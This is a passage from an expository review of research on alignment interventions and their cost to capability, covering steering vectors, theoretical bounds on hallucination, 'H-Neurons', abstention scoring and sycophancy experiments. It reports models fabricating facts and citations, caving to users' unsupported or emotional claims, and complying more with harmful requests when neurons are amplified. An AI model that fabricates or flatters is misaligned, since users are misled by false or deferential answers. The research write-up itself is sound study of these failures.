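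This theorem assumes that the change in the final layer grows in proportion to the steering strength, and that this change cleanly separates aligned from misaligned answers. Wolf and colleagues found that the first assumption roughly held when the strength was small. The second is plausible because researchers build steering vectors by contrasting aligned and misaligned examples. A relaxed version of the theorem also allows exceptions for a few unlikely answers.

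The second theorem concerns questions unrelated to the steered behavior. Wolf and colleagues assume that on such questions, steering changes the scores of the most likely answers at random, without favoring right or wrong ones. Consider a question that a model gets right half the time, with two wrong answers at 25% each. Suppose steering raises the score of one wrong answer by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2. Because of the exponential, the first gains slightly more probability than the second loses, and the probability of the right answer falls from 50% to 49.5%. With changes of 0.4, it falls to 48.1%, so doubling the changes roughly quadruples the loss.

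In the general bound, P₀ is the probability of a correct answer before steering, q measures how quickly the random changes grow with steering strength, and a is a constant below 1:

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a · (1 + q²r²/2))

The bound is rather loose. If P₀ and a are both 0.5, it allows a 67% chance of a correct answer at zero steering, when the true figure is 50%. On a single question, random changes can also raise or lower the chance of a correct answer in proportion to the steering strength. These linear effects cancel only on average over many questions. So the theorem alone doesn't establish that accuracy follows a parabola near zero, and the experiments matter more than they would if the bound were tight.

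Wolf and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 13B toward harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat version toward harmful and racist ones. They built each steering vector from 128 contrasting pairs of prompts, then tested the models on 100 harmful instructions or 100 racist statements. Alignment followed the predicted S-shaped curve, and a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the models' usual behavior. For the harmful instructions, the curve is smooth partly because it averages over many instructions. The models always produced their single most likely answer, so the response to each instruction flipped abruptly, but the strength at which it flipped varied between instructions.

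They measured helpfulness with the same vectors on multiple-choice questions about international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science. The probability of a correct answer peaked near zero steering and fell along a rough parabola toward the 25% expected from guessing. The loss was still modest at a steering strength of 2.5. Performance on code-writing tests also peaked near zero steering.

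The shapes of the curves are good evidence for the theory, but the magnitudes agree less well. Wolf and colleagues fitted the curves with free parameters and got values of k between 0.5 and 3, while a direct estimate from the activations gave only 0.1 to 0.4. The choice of skills is a bigger limitation. Medical genetics has little to do with refusing harmful instructions, so these experiments cover the case in which a quadratic drop in performance is most likely.

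### Why shared machinery should make the cost linear

If the failure and the skill share machinery, steering no longer changes the scores of right and wrong answers at random. In the example with two wrong answers, suppose that steering raises both of their scores by 0.2. The probability of the right answer falls from 50% to 45.0%, and with changes of 0.4 it falls to 40.1%. The loss is much larger than with random changes, and it roughly doubles when the push doubles. Young's model gives the same linear relationship, since a straight push of length s changes the skill by s cos α. Neither paper draws this conclusion about steering, but combining them suggests that shared machinery makes the loss linear again.

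The practical difference is greatest for gentle steering. When the loss is quadratic, halving the push halves the gain but quarters the loss, so a gentle enough push loses very little compared with what it gains. When the loss is linear, halving a small push halves both, so weaker steering doesn't improve the trade-off. To improve it, a developer would have to steer at right angles to the skill, which leaves only the quadratic loss but reduces the gain to √(1 − τ) of what a straight push of the same size achieves.

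There is an important exception. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove for a simplified model that steering in any direction raises the average prediction error quadratically, with no linear term. The linear term vanishes because they assume that training has already minimized the error, so its slope is zero in every direction. In all the language models they tested, from small ones to models with several billion parameters, the error on a million tokens of web text also leveled out to a minimum around zero steering.

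When a skill is at its peak in this sense, Young's capability direction doesn't exist, because no direction improves the skill. Overlap then determines how steeply the loss curves. If the skill is sensitive to movement along only one direction, a straight push of length s reduces the skill by an amount proportional to s² cos² α, or s²τ. The tax rate's missing sign doesn't matter here, because moving either way makes the skill worse.

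Whether a small intervention harms a skill in proportion to its strength or hardly at all probably depends on the skill. Pretraining directly minimizes the error in predicting text, so small changes plausibly do little harm to that skill. But a more deferential model presumably accepts more corrections of every kind, including good ones, so even a small reduction in deference should make it accept fewer good corrections. The weight-removal experiment by Shapira and colleagues fits this, as their models accepted fewer good corrections once they yielded less, but a single strength of intervention can't distinguish a linear loss from a quadratic one. Steering gently in both directions could, because a linear effect should improve the skill in one direction and worsen it in the other, whereas a skill at its peak should get worse in both.

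### How far the assumptions hold

Young's geometry assumes that safety and skill correspond to straight directions. Defining c as the direction of fastest improvement helps, since even a curved relationship is nearly straight over a short enough distance. But changes of equal length can have very different effects on a model's outputs, so Young's extended version rescales the space to make length reflect the effect on outputs, then measures the angles. An ordinary cosine between two raw directions may therefore give a wrong estimate of how much skill is lost by removing the unwanted behavior.

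The approximation breaks down over longer distances. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that under very strong steering, a transformer's output stops depending on the prompt and the error levels off, so neither a line nor a parabola can describe the whole range. Their theory also predicts that as steering gets stronger, most words associated with the target concept become more likely up to a point, then less likely as a few words dominate. They observed this pattern in the models they tested.

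The directions a skill depends on can also move during training. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) study fine-tuning that starts at right angles to these sensitive directions. Because the fine-tuning objective is curved, the path can still bend toward them. Under their conditions, movement into the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the loss of skill grows with the square of that movement. Early in training, doubling the time could therefore multiply the loss of skill by 16.

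Springer and colleagues' claim that this degradation is inevitable holds only under their assumption that the objective bends the path in the harmful direction. Their experiments test another part of the theory. In two small models, the overlap between the weight changes and the safety-sensitive directions separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones when all weights could change, but not under low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts the update to a few directions. Methods that prevent training from moving the weights along the directions a skill uses would at least have to keep updating their estimate of those directions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does so periodically.

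Young also works at one layer at a time. Two directions that are perpendicular at one layer can still affect each other in later layers, as *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found for directions that control refusal. In principle, the direction of fastest improvement includes these later interactions, because it reflects the effect on the finished answer. But Young suggests measuring directions with probes, which detect information at a layer whether or not later layers use it. The angle can differ between layers, though, so a developer can intervene where it is most favorable.

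Reducing a skill to a gradient, the direction of fastest improvement, is hard because test accuracy jumps when an answer changes from wrong to right and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* instead uses the gradients of prediction errors on small reference datasets for reasoning, coding and other abilities. The estimated loss of capability from removing a behavior is then only as good as the dataset. A set of coding problems, for example, would not measure changes in the model's willingness to accept a reference note about Max Bruch.

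Averaging over prompts can hide losses too. If a change makes a model better at accepting corrections from reference works and equally worse at accepting them from experts, the average effect is zero and the skill counts as unharmed in Young's model. Young notes that the theory describes average performance and doesn't cover the worst cases.

The same averaging can make removing the behavior look more damaging to the capability than it is. Young's frontier treats δ as one representative change, whereas a real change to the weights shifts the activations differently on every prompt. If a model can tell a bare "are you sure?" from an objection with evidence, a developer could in principle push against yielding only when the evidence is missing. The skill would then survive even if the two directions were almost parallel, because the push would be absent on prompts that require the skill.

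## Fabrication and fluent generalization

A model that could only repeat its training text would never invent a fact, but it would be useless for new questions. To write new sentences, a model has to assign them some probability, and for many kinds of fact almost every new sentence is false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this to derive a lower bound on how often a model fabricates after pretraining.

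### Facts that appear once

The bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. No rule predicts such a fact, so a model that hasn't read it can't work it out. But a model can learn the rule behind an inequality such as 572 < 120523, so the bound gives no reason to expect errors there.

Suppose the training text contains a million lunch reports, all true, and 200,000 of them describe a lunch that appears nowhere else. Alan Turing's classic estimate of the chance that the next item will be new is the share of items seen exactly once. So about 20% of future true lunch reports will describe lunches absent from the training text. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things occur, must assign about 20% of its probability to unseen reports. It has no basis for separating the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly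 all of the 20% goes to fabrications.

With n training documents, the simplest version of the bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

fabrication rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

If there are a million possible falsehoods for every true report and the miscalibration is 0.02, this gives 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 17%.

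Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, that each document states at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. Real conditions are mostly less favorable to the model. Their more restrictive assumption is that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. This fails when people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns their habits can fabricate less. One version of the bound needs only part of this assumption, but *Innovation* (2026) notes that this version becomes vacuous once the training text is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

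Invented references don't fit this explanation well. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a published article usually appears in many places, so calibration doesn't require a model to make titles up, yet models still do. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for references on computer science topics. When the models were asked for five references, only 22% to 57% of the titles were right, depending on the model. Limited capacity may be the cause, in which case a better model could fabricate fewer references without predicting text any worse.

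### Telling valid statements from false ones

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to errors of every kind by turning the model into a classifier. If there are E possible erroneous statements, the classifier accepts a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The test set is half valid statements, drawn as in the training text, and half random errors. With V valid statements in total and δ for the miscalibration at the threshold, the result is

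generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

In the proof, an erroneous statement above the threshold makes up more than 1/E of the model's output but only 1/(2E) of the test set, so its share of the output is more than twice its share of the test set. For valid statements below the threshold, the proof uses calibration. The model's output must fall below the threshold about as often as real text does. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most V/E of the model's output, so the rest of the output below the threshold is erroneous. If the classifier gets 10% of the test wrong, V/E is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, then at least 17% of what the model generates is wrong.

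This connects fabrication to the familiar reasons why classifiers fail, some of which can be fixed. Across ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly, so better generalization fixed that error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Better generalization would not help there, because birthdays follow no pattern.

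The 2023 bound is vacuous for birthdays because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term alone is more than 0.8. Kalai and colleagues replace that term with 2/364, but their term for sample size is larger. With 100 million training examples, of which 20% give a birthday that appears only once, a base model errs on at least 18% of birthday questions, minus any miscalibration. They also describe a calibrated algorithm that errs on about 20%, so the bound is nearly tight.

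Neither bound makes fabrication inevitable for an assistant. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never fabricates. It isn't calibrated in the required sense, but users have little reason to mind. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which Kalai and Vempala describe as a tradeoff for fewer hallucinations. The bounds therefore establish a conflict between avoiding falsehood and predicting text, but they don't identify which neurons do either. A model can keep everything it learned about producing plausible statements and still decline to assert some of them.

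### Breadth and validity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, found a related tension without assuming anything about probabilities. In their setting, an adversary picks a language, which is a set of strings, from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, an algorithm must produce a string it has not yet seen. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings belong to the language. Nobody tells it when a string is wrong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that success is always possible, even when no algorithm could work out which language the adversary picked. Their algorithm succeeds by moving to ever more restrictive candidates, so it may end up producing only a narrow part of the language, as *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains.

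A small example shows why breadth is harder. Suppose the language contains either all whole numbers or all but one. An algorithm that always names a number larger than any it has seen soon passes the missing number, if there is one, and makes no more errors. But a fully broad algorithm must be able to name every valid number it hasn't yet seen. If it never rules out 7, it will keep making an error whenever 7 is the missing number. If it rules out 7 after the adversary has withheld it for long enough, the adversary can reveal 7 and withhold 12 instead. The adversary can repeat this forever, so the algorithm keeps excluding valid numbers.

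Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that if no algorithm can identify the adversary's choice from the list, then none can be both valid and fully broad. Their proof covers algorithms for which one can always compute whether a given string is among the possible outputs. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently reached a similar negative result.

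These results apply when complete breadth is required, and a slightly weaker requirement leads to different results. In the example, an algorithm that excludes only the smallest number it hasn't seen eventually stops making errors, and it never leaves out more than one valid number at a time. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that covering a positive fraction of the language is compatible with validity in general. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), even near-perfect breadth is possible when measured along a fixed ordering of the strings. With a more local measure, though, there are some lists of languages for which every valid algorithm leaves arbitrarily large gaps.

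The assumption that the algorithm sees only valid examples probably matters most for real models, because developers also show models which of their answers were wrong. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) leaves open what kinds of extra information would remove the conflict. The algorithm must also produce a string every time, whereas an assistant can decline to answer.

This tension appears when a user asks for more output. In the citation study, one 30-billion-parameter model got 57.1% of titles right when asked for five references and 32.5% when asked for fifteen, or about 2.9 and 4.9 correct titles per request. The ten extra references therefore added about two correct titles and eight wrong ones.

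### A sense of familiarity

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a mechanism that controls whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, declines to answer a question. A "can't answer" signal is active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball" because his name activates these features. When asked about an invented person called Michael Batkin, the signal stays on and the model declines to answer. Artificially activating the familiarity features made the model claim that Batkin played chess.

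The model can fabricate an answer when it recognizes a person's name but doesn't know the particular fact requested. When researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he had not written. Recognizing his name had presumably suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model could not recall a correct title.

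*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found directions for known and unknown entities in other models. According to Cavus and colleagues, the mechanisms it identified in base models also influenced the behavior of the chat versions. This suggests that later training builds refusals on an ability to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities that the model had already learned in pretraining.

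On this account, fabrication and correct recall share the step that permits an answer, but the step that supplies the answer can be quite separate. A developer could therefore make the first step stricter without damaging the model's stored knowledge. The model would then refuse to answer questions about people it recognizes only weakly, even when it has stored many facts about them. It would be better to make permission depend on whether the model can recall the specific fact. The evidence comes from a few models and a modest range of questions, so it doesn't show how much fabrication works this way.

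### H-Neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for individual neurons that distinguish false answers from true ones. They asked six models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, without ever declining. While the model was writing the words that stated the answer, they measured the size of each neuron's output relative to the whole output of its MLP.

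Next, they trained a linear classifier to detect wrong answers, with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero. They used correct answers and the words around each answer as negative examples, so that the classifier would not select neurons that are active whenever a model states a fact or writes a sentence. The neurons that kept a positive weight are the H-Neurons, which make up between 10 and 350 of every million neurons.

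The table gives the classifiers' accuracy at detecting false answers, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in parentheses. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | H-Neurons per million | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 350 | 78% (62%) | 76% (59%) | 91% (81%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10 | 81% (61%) | 70% (53%) | 87% (57%) |
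| Gemma-3-4B | 100 | 77% (62%) | 71% (56%) | 72% (57%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 180 | 84% (65%) | 72% (62%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 70% (56%) | 66% (53%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 83% (68%) | 74% (67%) | 97% (70%) |

Gao and colleagues describe the improvement over random neurons as consistent across all models and settings, but Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. On questions about invented things, such as a nonexistent medicine, its H-Neurons did worse than both random neurons and guessing. This test is the closest to fabrication in the strict sense, since a wrong trivia answer may just repeat a common error.

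Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), followed a misleading passage, dropped a correct answer when the user expressed doubt, and complied with harmful requests. All four rates generally rose as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the response is false or unsafe. Fabrication would be an example, because a user who asks a question expects an answer.

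The effects were fairly small and not always smooth. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, tripling the activations raised compliance by only five or six points. In Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy rose and then fell. This stage of the main experiments also lacks a comparison with random neurons, so some of the changes could come from disturbing the network, regardless of which neurons were scaled.

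If the interpretation is right, suppressing these neurons puts helpfulness at greater risk than fluent generalization. Gao and colleagues concede that simple suppression or amplification is not enough to reduce hallucination while preserving a model's usefulness. In their misleading-passage test, for example, the model has to answer from a passage that contradicts common knowledge. An answer that follows the passage is correct under the benchmark's scoring, but Gao and colleagues count it as over-compliance. A user who asks what follows from a hypothetical text, or from a document newer than the model, wants this behavior.

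They also found that the classifiers, trained on the finished assistants, could detect false answers in the corresponding base models. Later training had changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. These findings fit the statistical argument that the tendency begins in pretraining, although a neuron can predict false answers in a base model without causing them.

### Whether the neurons control fabrication

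Later studies reproduced the detection results but disagree about how general the signal is. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers in six domains on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one (0.5 for guessing). It averaged 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 when they applied a classifier to a different domain. They conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature.

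That conclusion is too strong because several of the tasks involve classification, such as deciding whether a financial phrase is positive or negative, whether a moral judgment is acceptable, or whether code is vulnerable. A mistake on these tasks is more an error of judgment than an invented fact. Cavus and colleagues tested only factual questions. Their classifier, trained on general trivia, reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on questions from web searches, but no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. Factual errors may therefore share a signal that many different neurons carry.

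*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews et al., 2026) found the same redundancy on medical questions. The best classifiers had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86 across four models, and classifiers using 500 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer did almost as well. Selecting neurons carefully helped only when the classifier could use fewer than about 50.

Attempts to change the answers mostly failed. Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance variation. Vankadaru and colleagues found no significant difference between targeted steering and controls in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 wrong answers, too few to detect a moderate effect.

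Cavus and colleagues report a significant causal effect, and take it to hold for the selected neurons as a group even though other neurons might work equally well. But suppressing the selected neurons made the models less accurate, by 2.4 points in one and 0.9 in the other. The significance tests compare suppressing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged, yet switching off random neurons in the first model also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The scoring also counts refusals as wrong, so the lost points could reflect either lucky guesses that became refusals or real damage to recall.

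Accuracy is a poor test of whether these neurons drive guessing. Suppressing guessing can't supply a fact the model lacks, so a successful intervention would turn wrong answers into "I don't know" and leave the number of right answers unchanged or slightly lower. Many of these tests were multiple choice, with no option to decline. The null results are good evidence that H-Neurons don't prevent correct answers, but they leave Gao and colleagues' claim about compliance largely untested.

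Citations are the exception, since suppression made some of them more accurate. Chen, Quan and colleagues selected separate sets of neurons for the title, authors, year, venue and digital identifier of a reference in the model Qwen2.5-32B. Switching off the 224 title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and quadrupling their activations lowered it to 4.7%. Switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7% but lowered that of correct titles from 76.3% to 69.1%. Switching off the year and venue neurons made those fields less accurate.

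Each condition had only about a hundred references, so a gain of six points means six or seven references. Across the five fields, the advantage over switching off random neurons narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). Switching off an equal number of random neurons, a tiny fraction of the network, also lowered title accuracy to 59.9%, a surprising drop that suggests the measurements are noisy. The model was free to cite any paper, so accuracy could also have risen because it cited better-known ones.

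### What abstention costs

Developers can also leave the generating machinery alone and train the model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that current tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for declining. Human raters may also discourage it. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and models trained to imitate those raters inherit the preference.

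Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns one point, declining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and at t = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The same scoring could serve as a reward in training. By choosing the penalty, a developer also decides how many right answers they are willing to lose to prevent one wrong one.

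Vankadaru and colleagues' detection results allow a rough estimate of how many correct answers a model would lose by declining when it is likely to be wrong. Llama-3.1-8B answered 20.8% of their medical questions wrongly. The table shows what would remain of 1,000 answers if the model declined whenever their classifier flagged a likely error, at increasingly strict settings of the classifier. The guess rate is the number of false answers as a share of false answers and declined questions combined.

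| Wrong answers caught | Correct answers left | False answers left | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 792 | 208 | 100% |
| 50% | 718 | 104 | 37% |
| 70% | 654 | 62 | 18% |
| 80% | 605 | 42 | 11% |
| 90% | 527 | 21 | 4% |

Preventing the first half of the false answers also loses 74 correct ones, about 0.7 for each false answer. Going from 80% to 90% prevents only 21 more false answers and loses 78 more correct ones, almost four for each. With a penalty of 1 point per false answer, the best of these settings prevents half of the errors, and with a penalty of 3 it prevents 80%. Under ordinary grading, the best setting prevents none. Some of the lost answers were lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, so the table overstates the loss of real knowledge.

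None of these settings changes the model's knowledge. Right answers are lost along with false ones because the model's self-assessment is imperfect. A classifier that separated the two perfectly would remove every false answer without losing any right ones. Better detection is therefore useful to developers even where suppressing neurons fails.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. In October and November 2026 it reported guess rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon was also the firm's top-ranked model in October, so a model can have both a low guess rate and high general ability.

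How often a model misleads its users depends on its accuracy as well as its guess rate. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives false answers to 10% of all questions, while one that answers 40% correctly and guesses on a fifth of the rest gives false answers to 12%. The guess rate also doesn't measure how many correct answers are lost when a model is trained to decline. In the table, the rate falls to 4% only after a third of the correct answers are lost. To measure that loss, a tester would have to compare the same model with and without the training.

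### Invention that users want

Some users want a model to make things up. Kalai and colleagues write that later training should stop a model from stating confident falsehoods, except in fiction. A novelist who asks for a minor character's birthday wants a plausible date, and "I don't know" would be a failure. The whole process that produces this date is probably the same one that fabricates a real person's birthday, but in the second case the model presents the date as fact.

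None of the neuron studies tested story writing, which suppressing H-Neurons could harm. Accepting the premise that cats have feathers is a mistake in an encyclopedia but normal in a fantasy game. If H-Neurons promote acceptance in both, suppressing them everywhere would make a model a worse collaborator. Confidence thresholds are less likely to cause this problem if the developer applies them only to requests for facts, because a story has no correct answer to be unsure about. Brainstorming falls between fiction and factual answers, since a user who asks for twenty hypotheses about a disease wants breadth and will accept that most are wrong, but still expects the supporting facts to be true.

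A developer can test for the damage with a single invented name, such as Michael Batkin. After training, the model should decline to say which sport Batkin plays but still be able to write a story in which he wins a chess tournament.

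## Flattery and helpfulness

Researchers explain sycophancy in two main ways. The older explanation is that training on human ratings teaches models to seek approval. Shapira and colleagues propose that factual sycophancy is in-context updating that gives too much weight to the user's unsupported claims.

A model might defer to users because it seeks approval or because it misjudges evidence. If it seeks approval, a developer could presumably train it to resist users without changing how it treats a textbook, but if it misjudges evidence, the same training may make it ignore textbooks too. Both explanations can be true, since training for approval may have taught the model to overweight what users say.

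### Who makes the claim and who sees the answer

Shapira and colleagues tested four commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They attributed the claim to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several agreeing sources or a lookup tool.

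The models changed their answers far more often in response to credible sources than to the user, and more often in response to the user than to a friend. They also followed an independent source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's option.

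The models might still answer differently because the user will read the reply. To test this, the researchers told them either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, they added that the score depended only on correctness. The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both conditions. Separate checks, including a small game in which the best move depended on who received the reply, confirmed that the models distinguished between the two audiences.

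This is good evidence against the idea that models work out what will please the reader, but weaker evidence against approval-seeking as a habit. A model that learned a habit of agreeing during training could agree even when there was no one to please.

Some results also fit the updating account less well. Shapira and colleagues gave two small open models prompts such as "I really want the answer to be B". A wish is not evidence, yet Qwen2.5-7B gave in on 74% of these questions, compared with 51% when users stated a belief or a doubt. For Llama-3.1-8B, both rates were about 57%. The prompts differed in other ways too, but it is hard to see why a wish would have any effect if the model were only updating on evidence. Gao and colleagues found that amplifying H-Neurons tended to raise sycophancy along with other forms of compliance, which also suggests that sycophancy comes partly from a tendency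 to accommodate the user.

The effect of a user's emotional appeal may vary between models. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), Aamir and Bin Adil challenged correct trivia answers in several ways. Llama-3.2-1B switched to a wrong answer 52% of the time when the user wrote "That answer really upsets me" and asked it to think again, but 38% of the time after a bare "Are you sure?". Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the opposite pattern, switching 38% of the time after the emotional appeal and 50% after the bare question.

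### Discernment and stubbornness

A model that seldom defers to users may be good at judging claims, or it may resist suggestions whether or not they are correct. To find out which, Shapira and colleagues measured how often each model adopted suggestions from a user and from a source described as reliable. Half of the suggestions corrected a wrong answer, and the other half contradicted a right one.

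Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%, so Opus 5 would score far better on a test of deference to users. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 therefore distinguished much less between the two, since a credible source raised the odds of adoption only 1.4-fold over a user, compared with about 14-fold for Sonnet 5.

Opus 5 may simply hold its first answers more firmly, so the researchers also compared each model with itself, using system prompts that discouraged agreeing with the user and, for open models, steering as well. The drop in adoption of users' suggestions correlated with the drop for credible sources, at 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones. The prompts mentioned only the user, so the drop for other sources was a side effect.

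However, the two drops can differ in size even when the correlation is high. If every method cut deference to users four times as much as deference to sources, the correlation would be perfect and the methods would still be useful.

### Weights that serve both behaviors

Shapira and colleagues' pruning experiment, which set 1,000 weights to zero, tests more directly whether the two behaviors share machinery. The researchers collected 512 cases in which a model had yielded to a user without good reason. They used gradients to estimate how much zeroing each weight would suppress those answers and how much it would disturb 512 ordinary ones. They protected the weights that mattered most for the ordinary answers and zeroed the best remaining candidates. They did not use claims from credible sources to select the weights.

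On new questions, pruning lowered the rate of yielding from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zeroing random weights of similar size in the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

The table shows how far a claim moved each model toward the suggested answer, in log-odds. A movement of 1 multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.7.

| Model | Claim | Before pruning | After pruning | Reduction |
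|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | User asserts a wrong answer | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reliable source asserts the right answer | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

In Llama, pruning weakened the model's response to good corrections more than it weakened the sycophancy it was meant to remove. The result was better in Qwen, but its response to good corrections still fell by a quarter.

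This could happen even if some of the 1,000 weights served only sycophancy and others served only updating. To check, Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. The two searches shared 30% of their weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama. When they repeated the sycophancy search with fresh examples, the overlap was 70% and 85%, so the method doesn't find all the same weights even for a single behavior. A search based on factual recall shared 1% or less. Many individual weights therefore seem to support both behaviors. A natural next experiment would zero only the weights that the sycophancy search found and the reliable-source search did not.

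Most benchmark scores stayed within about three points of the original. Qwen's scores fell the most, from 67.9% to 64.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 40.9% to 37.2% on a Python test. Random pruning left both scores nearly unchanged, so updating may not be the only skill that got worse.

A system prompt asking the model not to be overly agreeable was easier to implement but did more harm. In Llama, it cut the rate of yielding to users' claims to 21.8%, but accuracy on trivia questions fell from 62.4% to 37.2%, even though those questions contained no such claims.

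### When "Are you sure?" helps

A bare challenge contains no evidence, but it can still prompt a model to check its work. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both possible effects. Lee asked multiple-choice questions, replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to every answer, and recorded the final choice. The cave rate k is the share of right answers that become wrong, and the correction rate c is the share of wrong answers that become right. If a is the accuracy before the challenge, the challenge changes accuracy by

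Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

When Lee let Qwen3-4B write up to 1,024 tokens before its final answer, a was 0.66, c was 0.432 and k was 0.136:

Δ = 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.147 − 0.090 = 0.057

Out of 1,000 questions, the model would correct 147 wrong answers and spoil 90 right ones, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. The gain disappears when the model's initial accuracy, a, reaches c/(c + k), where c is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects and k is the fraction of right answers it spoils. That threshold is 76% here. On easier questions, where the model starts above 76%, the challenge would lower accuracy if both rates stayed the same.

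With replies limited to 96 tokens, the correction rate was only 12.3% and the cave rate was 8.4%. This lowered the break-even accuracy to 59%, and the challenge reduced the model's accuracy by 1.3 points. Longer replies made Qwen3-4B better at correcting errors, but they didn't make it cave less.

Very small models seem to gain nothing from being challenged. Aamir and Bin Adil found that their two models switched from right answers to wrong ones 42% and 43% of the time, and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of wrong answers. By Lee's rule, a challenge would help such models only if fewer than about a quarter of their first answers were right. However, the study's questions were open-ended, so a model was much less likely to correct an answer by luck than on a four-option test.

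Lee also tried to stop the caving by steering. The direction was the difference between the average activations for right answers that the model kept and right answers that it abandoned. At the best setting, caving in Qwen3-4B fell from 6.1% to zero, but correction also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy after the challenge stayed the same because the model had almost stopped changing its answers. On a test that counted only abandoned right answers, this would have looked like a complete success.

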